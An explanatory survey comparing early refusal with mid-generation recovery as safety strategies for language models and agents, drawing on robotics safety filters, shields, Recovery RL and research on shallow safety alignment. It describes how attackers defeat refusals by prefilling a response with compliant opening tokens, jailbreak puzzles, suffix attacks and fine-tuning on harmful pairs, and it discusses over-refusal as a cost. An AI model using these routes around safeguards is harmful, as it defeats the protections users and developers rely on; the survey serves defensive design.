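# Early refusal and mid-generation recovery as strategies for safe generation

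## What early refusal and mid-generation recovery are

Early refusal and mid-generation recovery are two strategies for keeping a large language model from producing harmful text or taking harmful actions. In early refusal, the system declines a request before producing any substantive output or taking any action. In recovery, the system starts on the request, detects a problem partway through and returns to a safe course, for example by discarding a half-written answer and writing another, or by removing items it had added to a shopping cart.

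Refusal is the more established of the two. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, described prevention as the standard approach to safety training but doubted that it could ever be complete. People can phrase a harmful request in practically unlimited ways, including in code or in languages with little training data, and safety training covers a small sample of them. They proposed letting the model write, catch the bad text early and start over. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, approached the subject from robotics, where declining to act often gives no protection. For example, software that refuses to steer a car speeding toward an obstacle causes a crash.

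### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens: words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. To produce a response, the model takes the prompt and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software around it picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a token that marks the end comes up. For a prompt $x$ and a response of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole response is therefore

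$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a bad opening affects everything that follows. A model that has written "I'm sorry, but" will most likely finish a refusal, while one that has written "Sure, here is" will most likely provide what the user asked for. A model that has begun an unsafe text tends to keep writing unsafe text. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary generation has no way to take a token back.

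Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku during a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The prompt hid a dangerous word in a letter puzzle, which the model solved before beginning to answer. Its internal activity registered the danger well before it refused, but internal patterns that promote grammar and self-consistency kept the answer going until the end of a grammatical sentence. The same research found that Claude chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, so a model can write one token at a time and still plan many tokens ahead.

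Diffusion language models fill in the positions of a response over a series of denoising steps instead of writing from left to right, so "early" has to refer to the denoising step as well as a word's position in the response. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) tracked refusal words across the first 16 positions of responses from one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct. A refusal word was the top candidate at some point in all of the safe responses and in 98% of the responses that ended up unsafe. Refusal words persisted much longer in the safe responses before the model committed to a token.

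Many current models also generate reasoning before the visible reply. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers cannot switch this reasoning off on that model and do not see its text by default. A refusal after long hidden reasoning is still early, because the user has received nothing and the model has taken no action.

### How an agent acts

An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then writes either a final message, which ends the turn, or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A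 single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and each new output depends on the earlier calls and their results.

Tool calls change things outside the conversation. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and its closing message only reports on that work. Software can delete a paragraph before anyone reads it, but once an agent has sent an email, the model can't undo that by writing more text.

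The loop does offer a convenient checkpoint after the model writes a tool call and before the software runs it. At that point, a monitor (a component that scores a request, a partial response or a proposed action for risk) can inspect the call. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents a system that does this, and argues that ordinary content classifiers are poorly suited to the job. Llama Guard, a widely used moderation model, classifies a command that erases every file by the text around it, without taking into account that the erasure is irreversible.

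### When to intervene and what to do

The designer of a safeguard must choose when to intervene and how, and the word "refusal" tends to blur these two choices. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort external safeguards for chat models by whether they act on the prompt before the model receives it, during the model's computation, or on the finished output. Safeguards for agents can also intervene between actions. In Wang and colleagues' formal definition, however, a safeguard can only allow or block, and a block always replaces the response with a safe one, such as an apology, regardless of when it occurs.

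The remedy can vary as well. A system can:

- stop, and produce nothing further;
- restart, by discarding the response so far and writing a new one, which is the usual form of backtracking;
- revise, by editing the risky passage or the proposed action before passing it on;
- steer, by keeping what the model has written and changing what it writes next;
- hand over to a fallback model, which is a different and usually less capable model, or to a recovery policy, which is a behaviour built to restore safety;
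- undo, by returning the agent's environment to an earlier saved state (rollback).

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a guard that uses the same check to decide whether to stop a research agent or revise its work. At each stage, the guard gives the content a severity score. If the score is 3, it ends the whole process. If the score is 1 or 2, it revises the content and passes the revised version to the next stage.

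Stopping a response partway through without steering it back to safe content is late refusal, not recovery. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes an example, in which a classifier monitors the response as it streams to the user. When the classifier detects a violation, the stream ends with a code that marks a refusal. The developer then has to remove or rephrase the offending turn, or clear the conversation, because further requests in the same context will also be refused.

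The same kind of classifier can also trigger a hand-over to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how a developer can have a second model answer whatever the first was blocked from answering. If the block comes before any output, the second model answers from the beginning, so the system intervenes early but the user need not receive a refusal. If the block comes mid-response on a streaming connection, the second model continues from the partial text. If it comes mid-response on a non-streaming connection, the system drops the partial text and the second model starts over.

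A model can't always recover a reply that starts badly. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), a very small model writes the first words of a reply so that the user sees something at once, and a large model in the cloud finishes it. On 80 prompts that should not get a direct answer, the small model refused 31 on its own. The large model steered 33 of the other 49 replies to a harmless ending but failed to do so for the remaining 16, one in five of the original prompts.

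### Two requests under each option

Suppose a user asks a chat model why a certain class of laboratory chemicals becomes unstable in storage and what can make it explode. The question is dual-use because a lab manager needs the answer to store bottles safely, but a detailed enough answer could help someone cause an explosion on purpose. The model has begun to explain the chemistry and is moving towards the details of how to trigger an explosion.

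Suppose also that a shopping agent has a $50 budget, has put $70 of goods in the cart, and has a few steps left before checkout. Pandya and colleagues tested a simulated task like this, in which the agent could remove at most five items. The table shows what each user would receive, with early refusal in the top row for comparison.

| Response | Chemistry question | Shopping task |
|---|---|---|
| Decline before starting | An apology, perhaps with a pointer to official safety guidance | No cart and no purchase |
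| Stop partway | The first part of an explanation, cut off | A $70 cart, and a $70 order if checkout goes ahead |
| Restart | A new answer about safe storage | A new plan, with the $70 of goods still in the cart |
| Revise | The explanation with its risky passage rewritten | A cart from which the next step removes an item, where the agent had proposed adding one |
| Steer | An explanation that turns towards storage advice | A cart that shrinks as the agent's own next steps change |
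| Hand over | An answer that a fallback model finishes or replaces | A cart that a recovery policy has brought under $50 |
| Undo | No remedy for text the user has already read | The cart as it stood at the last saved point; after payment, a refund if the shop allows one |

Restarting can completely fix the chemistry answer, but it doesn't help with the cart. Even in chat, its value depends on what the user has already seen. Zhang and colleagues remove the discarded text when they return the finished response. Anthropic likewise tells developers to discard partial output after a refusal, but if an application displays words as they arrive, the user may already have read them.

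Stopping mostly just disappoints the user in the chemistry case, but it can itself be the failure in the shopping case. Pandya and colleagues measured something similar in a driving simulation, where they compared their safeguard with a monitor modelled on Llama Guard that could only halt in response to danger. The halting monitor had the lowest failure rate because a halted simulation cannot record a crash, but no more cars reached their goal safely with it than with the unprotected models.

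They then gave the halting monitor a recovery policy, but the success rate still barely improved. The monitor had learned to predict whether the next action would cause a collision, and by the time it raised a warning, there was often no way to avoid the collision. Timing and remedy are separate choices, but they have to work together. A recovery policy is useful only if the warning comes while the system is still in the safe set, the states from which some sequence of actions can avoid failure.

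The lab manager could also get a useful answer without any recovery. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained OpenAI models to choose among a direct answer, a refusal that offers alternatives, and a "safe completion", which gives general guidance without operational detail. They argued that when a model can only comply or refuse, its choice depends too much on how the request is worded. OpenAI's earlier model o3, for example, fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material but refused a blunter request for the same information. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) makes the same criticism and tests models on sets of prompts that keep the task roughly fixed while the intent changes from benign to dual-use to malicious.

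A safe completion is neither early refusal nor recovery, because the model plans the limited answer from the start and has no mistake to correct. Recovery will look better in a study that compares it with a bare apology than in one that compares it with a safe completion that gives the storage advice straight away.

### Errors, attacks and grounds for comparison

A false alarm occurs when a monitor reports danger where there is none. Wang and colleagues measure false alarms as the share of benign queries that a safeguard flags or blocks. Over-refusal means declining a request that the system could have answered safely. A false alarm leads to over-refusal if the system responds by refusing, but if it restarts instead, the user still gets an answer after a longer wait. Zhang and colleagues found that their models sometimes discarded safe text. Commercial systems also raise false alarms. Anthropic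 warns that harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can set off its classifiers.

Prefilling means starting the model's response with text that the model did not choose. It began as a convenience, and Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response* recommends it for skipping preambles and enforcing an output format. An attacker can use it to supply an agreement to help, so that the model continues from a point where it should already have refused. Claude models from version 4.6 on no longer accept prefilled text, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software vendor Agno. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can still prefill its responses. Prefilling is a particular problem for early refusal because it replaces the opening words in which a model would normally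 refuse.

Helpfulness, delay, computation and resistance to attack all matter when comparing the strategies. Helpfulness is how much of a legitimate request the model fulfills, so over-refusal reduces it. Delay is how long the user waits, and computation includes what a monitor, a second model or a second answer needs. Resistance to attack is how well the safeguard withstands people who deliberately try to defeat it. For example, if a model can backtrack at any token, an attacker has to suppress backtracking throughout the response.

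The last difference is in what a builder or an outside judge can verify about each safeguard by proof, test or audit. When a model refuses a request before any output, a log entry with no output and no tool calls is good evidence that it delivered nothing harmful. Verifying that recovery will work requires knowing what the agent's actions do to the world. Pandya and colleagues used simulators for this, and they acknowledge that reliable simulators are still an open problem for many kinds of agent work.

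## Safe sets, shields and recovery policies in robotics

The theory of when recovery is still possible comes from control engineering, the study of how to steer machines such as cars, aircraft and robots. Control engineers have long dealt with states in which a machine is breaking no rule now but is certain to break one later. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which proposes extending the theory to generative AI, calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. To time a recovery, engineers need a way to calculate where these states begin.

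### The safety value and the safe set

A system's state, $x$, is the set of numbers needed to predict its behaviour, such as a car's position and speed. At each step the controller picks an action, $u$, and the system moves to a new state, $f(x, u, d)$, where the disturbance $d$ stands for everything the model leaves out, such as wind or worn brakes. The engineer specifies a failure set, $\mathcal{F}$, of states that the system must never enter.

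Some states outside the failure set are still unsafe. In *The Safety Filter* (2023), Hsu, Hu and Fisac give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. They define a safe set as a set of states that contains no failure states and in which some policy can keep the system indefinitely.

Small safe sets are easy to find. A robot that stands still among stationary objects will not collide with any of them, so the states in which it stands still form a safe set. Hsu and colleagues note, however, that customers may return a robot that does nothing. They also describe early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. A language model that refuses every request is safe in much the same way. Engineers therefore look for the largest safe set, $\Omega^*$, which contains every state from which some policy can still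 avoid failure.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, set out how to compute it. They start with a margin function, $g(x)$, which is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. Distance to failure is the usual choice. They then score an entire future by its lowest margin, because an hour of safe driving doesn't make up for one crash. The safety value is the best score that a controller can guarantee when the disturbances work against it:

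$$V(x) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{d}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ g(x_t), \qquad \Omega^* = \{x : V(x) \ge 0\}.$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all policies and $d$ over all sequences of disturbances within stated bounds. If $V(x)$ is 3 metres, the controller can stay at least 3 metres from failure under any of these disturbances. If $V(x)$ is negative, no policy can rule out failure. Planning for the worst case makes sense for cars, but Hsu and colleagues consider a small probability of failure acceptable for something like a robot vacuum cleaner.

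### The least restrictive safety filter

A safety filter combines a monitor, a recovery policy and a rule for switching between the recovery policy and the task policy. The safety value supplies all three. The lowest margin in any future occurs either now or later, so the value satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{d}\ V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

Suppose that $V(x)$ is at least zero. Then both terms in the braces are at least zero. The first term shows that the system is not failing now. The second shows that at least one action leads to another state with a value of at least zero, whatever the disturbance does. The same reasoning applies in that next state and in every state after it, so the system can stay safe indefinitely as long as each action keeps the value from going negative. The filter only has to enforce that condition:

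$$\phi(x,u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } \min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \ge 0,\\ \pi^*(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The recovery policy $\pi^*$ picks the action with the highest worst-case value. Engineers call this filter least restrictive because it blocks only the actions that could put the system in a state from which no policy can guarantee safety.

Engineers can design the task policy without considering safety and the filter without considering the task. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers can therefore change the main controller without verifying the filter again. This would greatly help anyone who replaces the language model behind a product every few months.

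Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter of this kind that took over from a human. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor shouted "recover" over the radio for the third time, the automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could do this without detecting that the pilot was unconscious, because it only had to calculate that the aircraft was about to hit the ground and that a pull-up would still work.

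### A braking example

Hobbs and colleagues work out the safe set exactly for a car driving straight at a wall. If the car is $\ell$ metres from the wall, is travelling at speed $v$ and can brake at a rate of up to $a$, it needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop. Its safety value is the distance left over after its hardest braking:

$$V = \ell - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car moving at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. An obstacle is 12 m away, so the safety value is 2 m. The controller chooses a new action every half second. The table shows the result of two possible actions.

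| Action for the next half second | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 7 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | −3 m |
| Brake fully | 7.6 m | 7.5 m/s | 5.6 m | 2 m |

A monitor that only checks whether the next step ends in a collision would pass both actions, since they leave the car at almost the same distance from the obstacle. But if the car keeps its speed for that step, it can no longer avoid a crash, and even with full braking it will hit the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s. The least restrictive filter checks the value in the last column, so it brakes at 12 m, and the car stops 2 m short of the obstacle.

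The filter starts braking even earlier, once the obstacle is less than 15 m away, because a car that holds its speed for another half second covers 5 m and must still have 10 m left to stop. Detection delay also matters. If the obstacle is 12 m away, the car has only 2 m to spare, and a monitor that takes 0.2 seconds to raise the alarm uses up all of it. The requirements for a safe hand-over in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, include enough lead time for sensing and switching, a justified estimate of the recoverable region, and rules for returning control.

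### Filters for larger systems

The car has only two state variables. The computation needed to find the exact safety value grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Many filters therefore use a smaller safe set that is easier to check.

Model predictive shielding is one such method. Before each action, the filter simulates the task policy's proposed action followed by the recovery policy. If the recovery policy brings the simulated system to a known safe state, such as a standstill, without a failure on the way, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it switches to the recovery policy, which passed the same test on the previous step and so still works. Hobbs and colleagues give other examples of safe end states, such as an aircraft circling in clear air and a spacecraft in a safe orbit.

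A weak recovery policy makes such a filter overcautious, because the filter has to intervene wherever that policy would fail, even if a better one would succeed. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods in this family by the set of states in which each filter stays inactive.

Another approach is to train a neural network to estimate the safety value. Networks can handle far more variables, but Hsu and colleagues caution that filters built on them have no guarantees.

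### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, solved the same problem for systems with a finite number of states. They wrote the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Their algorithm uses these rules and a simplified model of the environment to compute a shield, a safety filter that replaces or removes actions that would break the rules.

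The algorithm treats safety as a game between the system and its environment. The environment can make any move the model allows, the system responds with an action, and the system loses if it ever breaks a rule. The states from which the system can always win form the winning region, which serves as the safe set. The shield permits an action only if it keeps the system in the winning region, whatever the environment does.

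One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, users draw off up to 1 litre a second, and the valve must stay in each new position for three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield computed from it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a threshold the algorithm derived from the rules. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, which would fill a tank at 94 litres before the valve could close.

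Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield:

- A preemptive shield restricts the choices beforehand. At every step it gives the agent a list of safe actions, and the agent picks one of them.
- A post-posed shield corrects the chosen action. The agent picks freely, and the shield replaces the choice only if it is unsafe.

A preemptive shield requires an agent that can choose from a changing list of allowed actions. A post-posed shield also works on a finished agent that has no information about the shield, so it is easier to add to an existing system. But the replacement action may suit the task badly, because the shield can choose any safe action. The agent can reduce this problem by submitting a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. For a shopping agent, a preemptive shield would remove the payment tool while the cart is over budget, whereas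 a post-posed shield would intercept a payment call and replace it with a call that removes an item.

In a driving simulation, an agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without affecting the agent's performance.

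These guarantees depend on the model of the environment. If the real tank filled at 3 litres a second, the 93-litre limit would be wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model their method's main downside, but argue that it is unavoidable wherever an action's safety depends on the state of the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) reduces this need by inferring the model from observed behaviour while the agent runs, but the shield is then limited by the behaviour observed so far.

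### Control barrier functions

The least restrictive filter does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. If the task policy keeps pushing towards danger, control can switch back and forth at the edge of the safe set, which Hsu and colleagues say can make a robot's motion erratic. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" filters, which keep the recovery policy in charge until the system meets a release condition.

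A control barrier function avoids the sudden switch by limiting how fast the system may approach the edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it as a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set and for which the controller can always find an action satisfying

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The condition allows $h$ to fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set, where $h$ is large, but does not allow it to fall at the edge, so the system cannot leave the set. Among the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the task policy's choice.

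For the braking car, let $h$ be the safety value from before and let $\alpha(h)$ equal $h$ per second. At 10 m/s, the condition requires no braking until the obstacle is 20 m away. If the car were still travelling at 10 m/s closer to the obstacle, the filter would brake at 2.5 m/s² at 15 m, 4 m/s² at 12 m, and the full 5 m/s² only at 10 m. This filter starts braking earlier than the least restrictive one, but more gently.

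Ames and colleagues also show that the condition draws the system back towards the safe set if noise or modelling errors push it slightly outside. Finding a valid $h$ is difficult. Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods tend to work only for restricted classes of systems and scale poorly. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) avoids this problem for a robot hand by learning a safety value and using it as the barrier function. One setting controls how strongly the filter overrides the task policy near the edge of the safe set.

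### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) learns what is dangerous from examples of failure and requires neither a model of the environment nor written safety rules. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

The method uses two policies. A task policy learns only to complete the task, and a recovery policy learns only to reduce risk. A third component, the safety critic, is a neural network that estimates the risk of taking an action $u$ in a state $x$:

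$$Q_{\text{risk}}(x_t,u_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, c_{t+k}\right].$$

Here $c$ is 1 in a state that violates a constraint and 0 in any other state, and a violation ends the attempt. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of violations further in the future. If $\gamma$ were 1, the critic would estimate the probability of ever violating a constraint. The system compares the estimate with a threshold, $\varepsilon$, at every step:

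$$u_t = \begin{cases} u^{\text{task}}_t & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(x_t, u^{\text{task}}_t) \le \varepsilon,\\ u^{\text{rec}}_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The critic scores the proposed action as well as the state, so the recovery policy can replace a dangerous action before the robot carries it out.

Before the robot starts learning its task, the critic and the recovery policy train on offline examples of violations. These examples don't have to show anyone completing the task. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random points and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For a block-lifting task, they added noise to the controls near the blocks so that some would topple. That dataset had 20,000 steps, and only 363 of them contained violations.

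The recovery policy's interventions can also disrupt the task policy's training. Suppose the task policy proposes driving forward and the recovery policy turns left instead. If the training data records the action as a left turn, the task policy never learns what happens when it proposes driving forward, and it may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the action in the task policy's data, pairing "drive forward" with the result of turning left, so the policy learns that its proposal leads to a detour. The critic and the recovery policy still train on the action the robot actually took.

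They compared the method with five earlier ones, which built safety into the training of a single policy, on six simulated tasks:

- two tasks of steering a point past obstacles;
- a maze;
- a maze in which the agent received only camera images;
- lifting a red block without toppling its neighbours;
- the same lifting task with a moving arm in the way.

They also tested it on a da Vinci surgical robot. Using images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles.

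The performance measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with one added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the surgical robot. When violations are rare, a few more can change this ratio greatly. With 100 successes, for example, it falls from 101 to about 20 if violations rise from zero to four. The robot experiment also had only three runs per method and compared Recovery RL with just two alternatives, one of the five earlier safety methods and a policy with no safety training.

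On the block-lifting task, Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Performance dropped sharply without the offline training, but much less when the critic and the recovery policy stopped updating during the task. Without relabelling, the robot rarely succeeded. Cutting the offline data from 20,000 steps to 1,000 did little harm, but cutting it further hurt performance. On the lifting tasks, a recovery policy that learned to predict the results of its actions and planned ahead did far better than one that picked the least risky action directly.

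The table shows the share of violations that occurred when the recovery policy was already in control. It leaves out the two point-steering tasks, where violations were extremely rare.

| Task | Direct recovery policy | Planning recovery policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

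In most of the tasks, then, the critic detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. On the surgical robot, the critic missed the danger every time. A builder would need to fix a different component in each case, and the number of violations alone would not show which one.

Even a high share doesn't prove that the recovery policy was at fault, because Thananjeyan and colleagues count late alarms as recovery errors. Their settings suggest that some alarms were late. A violation certain to happen in $k$ steps contributes $\gamma^k$ to the critic's estimate. In the maze, they used a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, so a certain collision two steps away scored 0.25 and triggered recovery, but one three steps away scored 0.125 and did not. A higher discount gives earlier warnings, but they found that too high a discount made it hard to tell safe states from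 unsafe ones.

Thananjeyan and colleagues find the result encouraging because a system that can detect danger but not escape it could call for human help. That only works if the warning gives a person enough time to act, and two steps probably isn't enough.

### Whether a system will fail and whether it can be saved

Detecting that a system will fail if left alone requires a different monitor from detecting whether it can still be saved. Suppose the driver of the car has fallen asleep at 10 m/s. If left alone, the car will crash whether the obstacle is 30 m or 7 m away. Braking would stop it with 20 m to spare in the first case, but nothing could stop it in time in the second. A monitor trained only to predict crashes under the current driver would give both situations the same label, so its alarm would not show how much time was left.

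Such a monitor also depends on the task policy, so its predictions may be wrong if the driver wakes up or a better model replaces the old one. It can be overcautious too, because it would go off immediately if the task policy were bound to make a mistake in an hour. The safety value has neither problem because it measures the best that any policy could do. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes the resulting monitor as measuring whether a robot is doomed to fail "despite the robot's best efforts".

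A robot has to rely on the recovery policy it has. Model predictive shielding tests that policy directly by simulation. Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of failure when the task and recovery policies work together, so it may classify a state as too risky even if a better recovery policy could save it. This estimate is useful to a builder who has only one recovery policy, because the monitor should trigger recovery while that policy can still succeed, even if a perfect one could start later.

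### Assumptions that text strains

These methods assume that the builder knows the system's dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state. The dynamics of a chat response's text are simple, but safety usually depends on what a person does after reading it. *Human-AI Safety* describes a hypothetical safety filter that makes an AI's instructions specify a microwave-safe bowl. To know that the original wording was dangerous, the filter would have to predict that the user might put the wrong bowl in the microwave. Agents also interact with websites, servers and other people's software, and the builder has no equations for how these will respond.

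Robots also run into conditions that their models leave out. Fisac and colleagues trained a small drone to fly close to the ground and then switched on a fan that its model did not account for. A disturbance like this can cause a crash even with a safety filter in place. They compared the model's predictions with what happened in flight and let the recovery policy take over early when the two differed. An agent's safeguard could similarly become more cautious when a tool returns an unexpected result.

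The theory also assumes a measurable margin. The car's margin is in metres. An agent that handles money can have one in dollars, and Pandya and colleagues give a user's bank balance as an example in ReGuard, which adapts the safety value to language model agents. But no unit measures how far a half-written explanation of unstable chemicals is from being dangerous. A classifier can score it, but the score may jump from low to high when a single number appears in the text, so it gives much less warning than a distance that shrinks steadily. The builder could instead label each text harmful or harmless, as Recovery RL does with states. Hsu and colleagues point out that learning from such labels is slow because the system learns only from actual failures, while a continuous margin also lets it learn from near misses.

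Finally, a safe action has to exist. In chat one almost always does, since the model can stop or decline at any point. If the software holds text back until a check is complete, every state before harmful text is released is in the safe set, and the braking distance is close to zero. Agents can't always stop safely. If an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system, stopping leaves the records split between two places and continuing may spread an error, so the agent's builder has to prepare a way to reverse the move before it begins.

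## Refusing at the start of a response

A chat model can always decline safely, so early refusal needs only a way to decide which requests to decline and a model that keeps declining them when someone tries to persuade it to comply.

### How developers build refusals

Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and usually teach it to refuse in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. For a harmful request $x$ paired with a refusal $r$, training lowers the loss

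$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss is small when the model gives every token of the refusal a high probability.

The second stage is preference training, which judges whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own responses and a reward model, trained on people's preferences, scores them. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, writes the safety part of this as minimising

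$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Harm}(y)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The first term is the average harm of the model's responses, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. This term keeps training from damaging the model's other abilities. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), does not use a reward model. It trains the model to make a refusal more likely relative to a harmful answer to the same request.

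A developer can also use a separate classifier, such as Llama Guard, to block harmful requests before the main model runs. Another version uses less compute by taking the main model's activations at the end of the prompt as input.

When early refusal works, there is no harmful text to retract. It also leaves a single decision to inspect and saves computation, since a refusal can be one sentence, though Llama 2's refusal to explain how to break into a house was 325 tokens long. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, made the decision explicit by training models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a line reading COMPLY or REFUSE, and then the reply. Software can read and log that line. When they forced the line to read REFUSE, every reply was safe, even before training. When they removed the line but kept the assessment, one model did worse against human-written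 attacks than it had with no defence, so assessing intent did not help much unless the model also stated a decision. A log of these labels is only indirect evidence, because a reply can contradict its label.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2025) showed how much ordinary safety training depends on the opening words of a response. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

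They then forced the base versions of these models, which had no safety training, to begin their responses with a refusal phrase. The base Llama model's rate of harmful output fell from 68.6% to 16.4% with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to 8.7% and 1.0% with the same phrases. Base models have learned from ordinary text that someone who declines doesn't usually go on to help, so safety training can get most of its effect just by making a refusal phrase likely at the start.

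To see whether training had taken this shortcut, they compared the chat models with their base models token by token. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 instructions, and at each position $k$ in these answers they measured

$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far. $D_k$ is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. It was far higher over the first few tokens than later on.

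In the extreme case, training could cut the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and leave all the later tokens as likely as before. The complete answer would then have a probability of zero, but anyone who prefilled the response with the first token would get the rest. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never produced harmful output on its own, but it did so in 42.1% of cases when its response was prefilled with five tokens of a harmful answer.

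Refusals this shallow are also easy to train away. Fine-tuning the Llama chat model on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs raised its rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates to its weights, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. In a separate experiment, full fine-tuning on such pairs brought the rate to 88.9%, but to only 4.6% when Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens more heavily. I think this is the best evidence that the refusals depended on the opening tokens, since limiting changes to them was enough to preserve the refusals.

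To deepen the effect, they trained the Llama chat model further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. The refusal came at the start half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer otherwise. To preserve helpfulness, they also trained the model on ordinary instructions, with its own earlier answers as targets, and gave these 80% of the weight in training. The table shows how often prefilling led to harmful output after this training.

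| Harmful tokens supplied | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The benefit was smaller against attacks that add an optimised string of characters to the request. Their success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Further fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the training.

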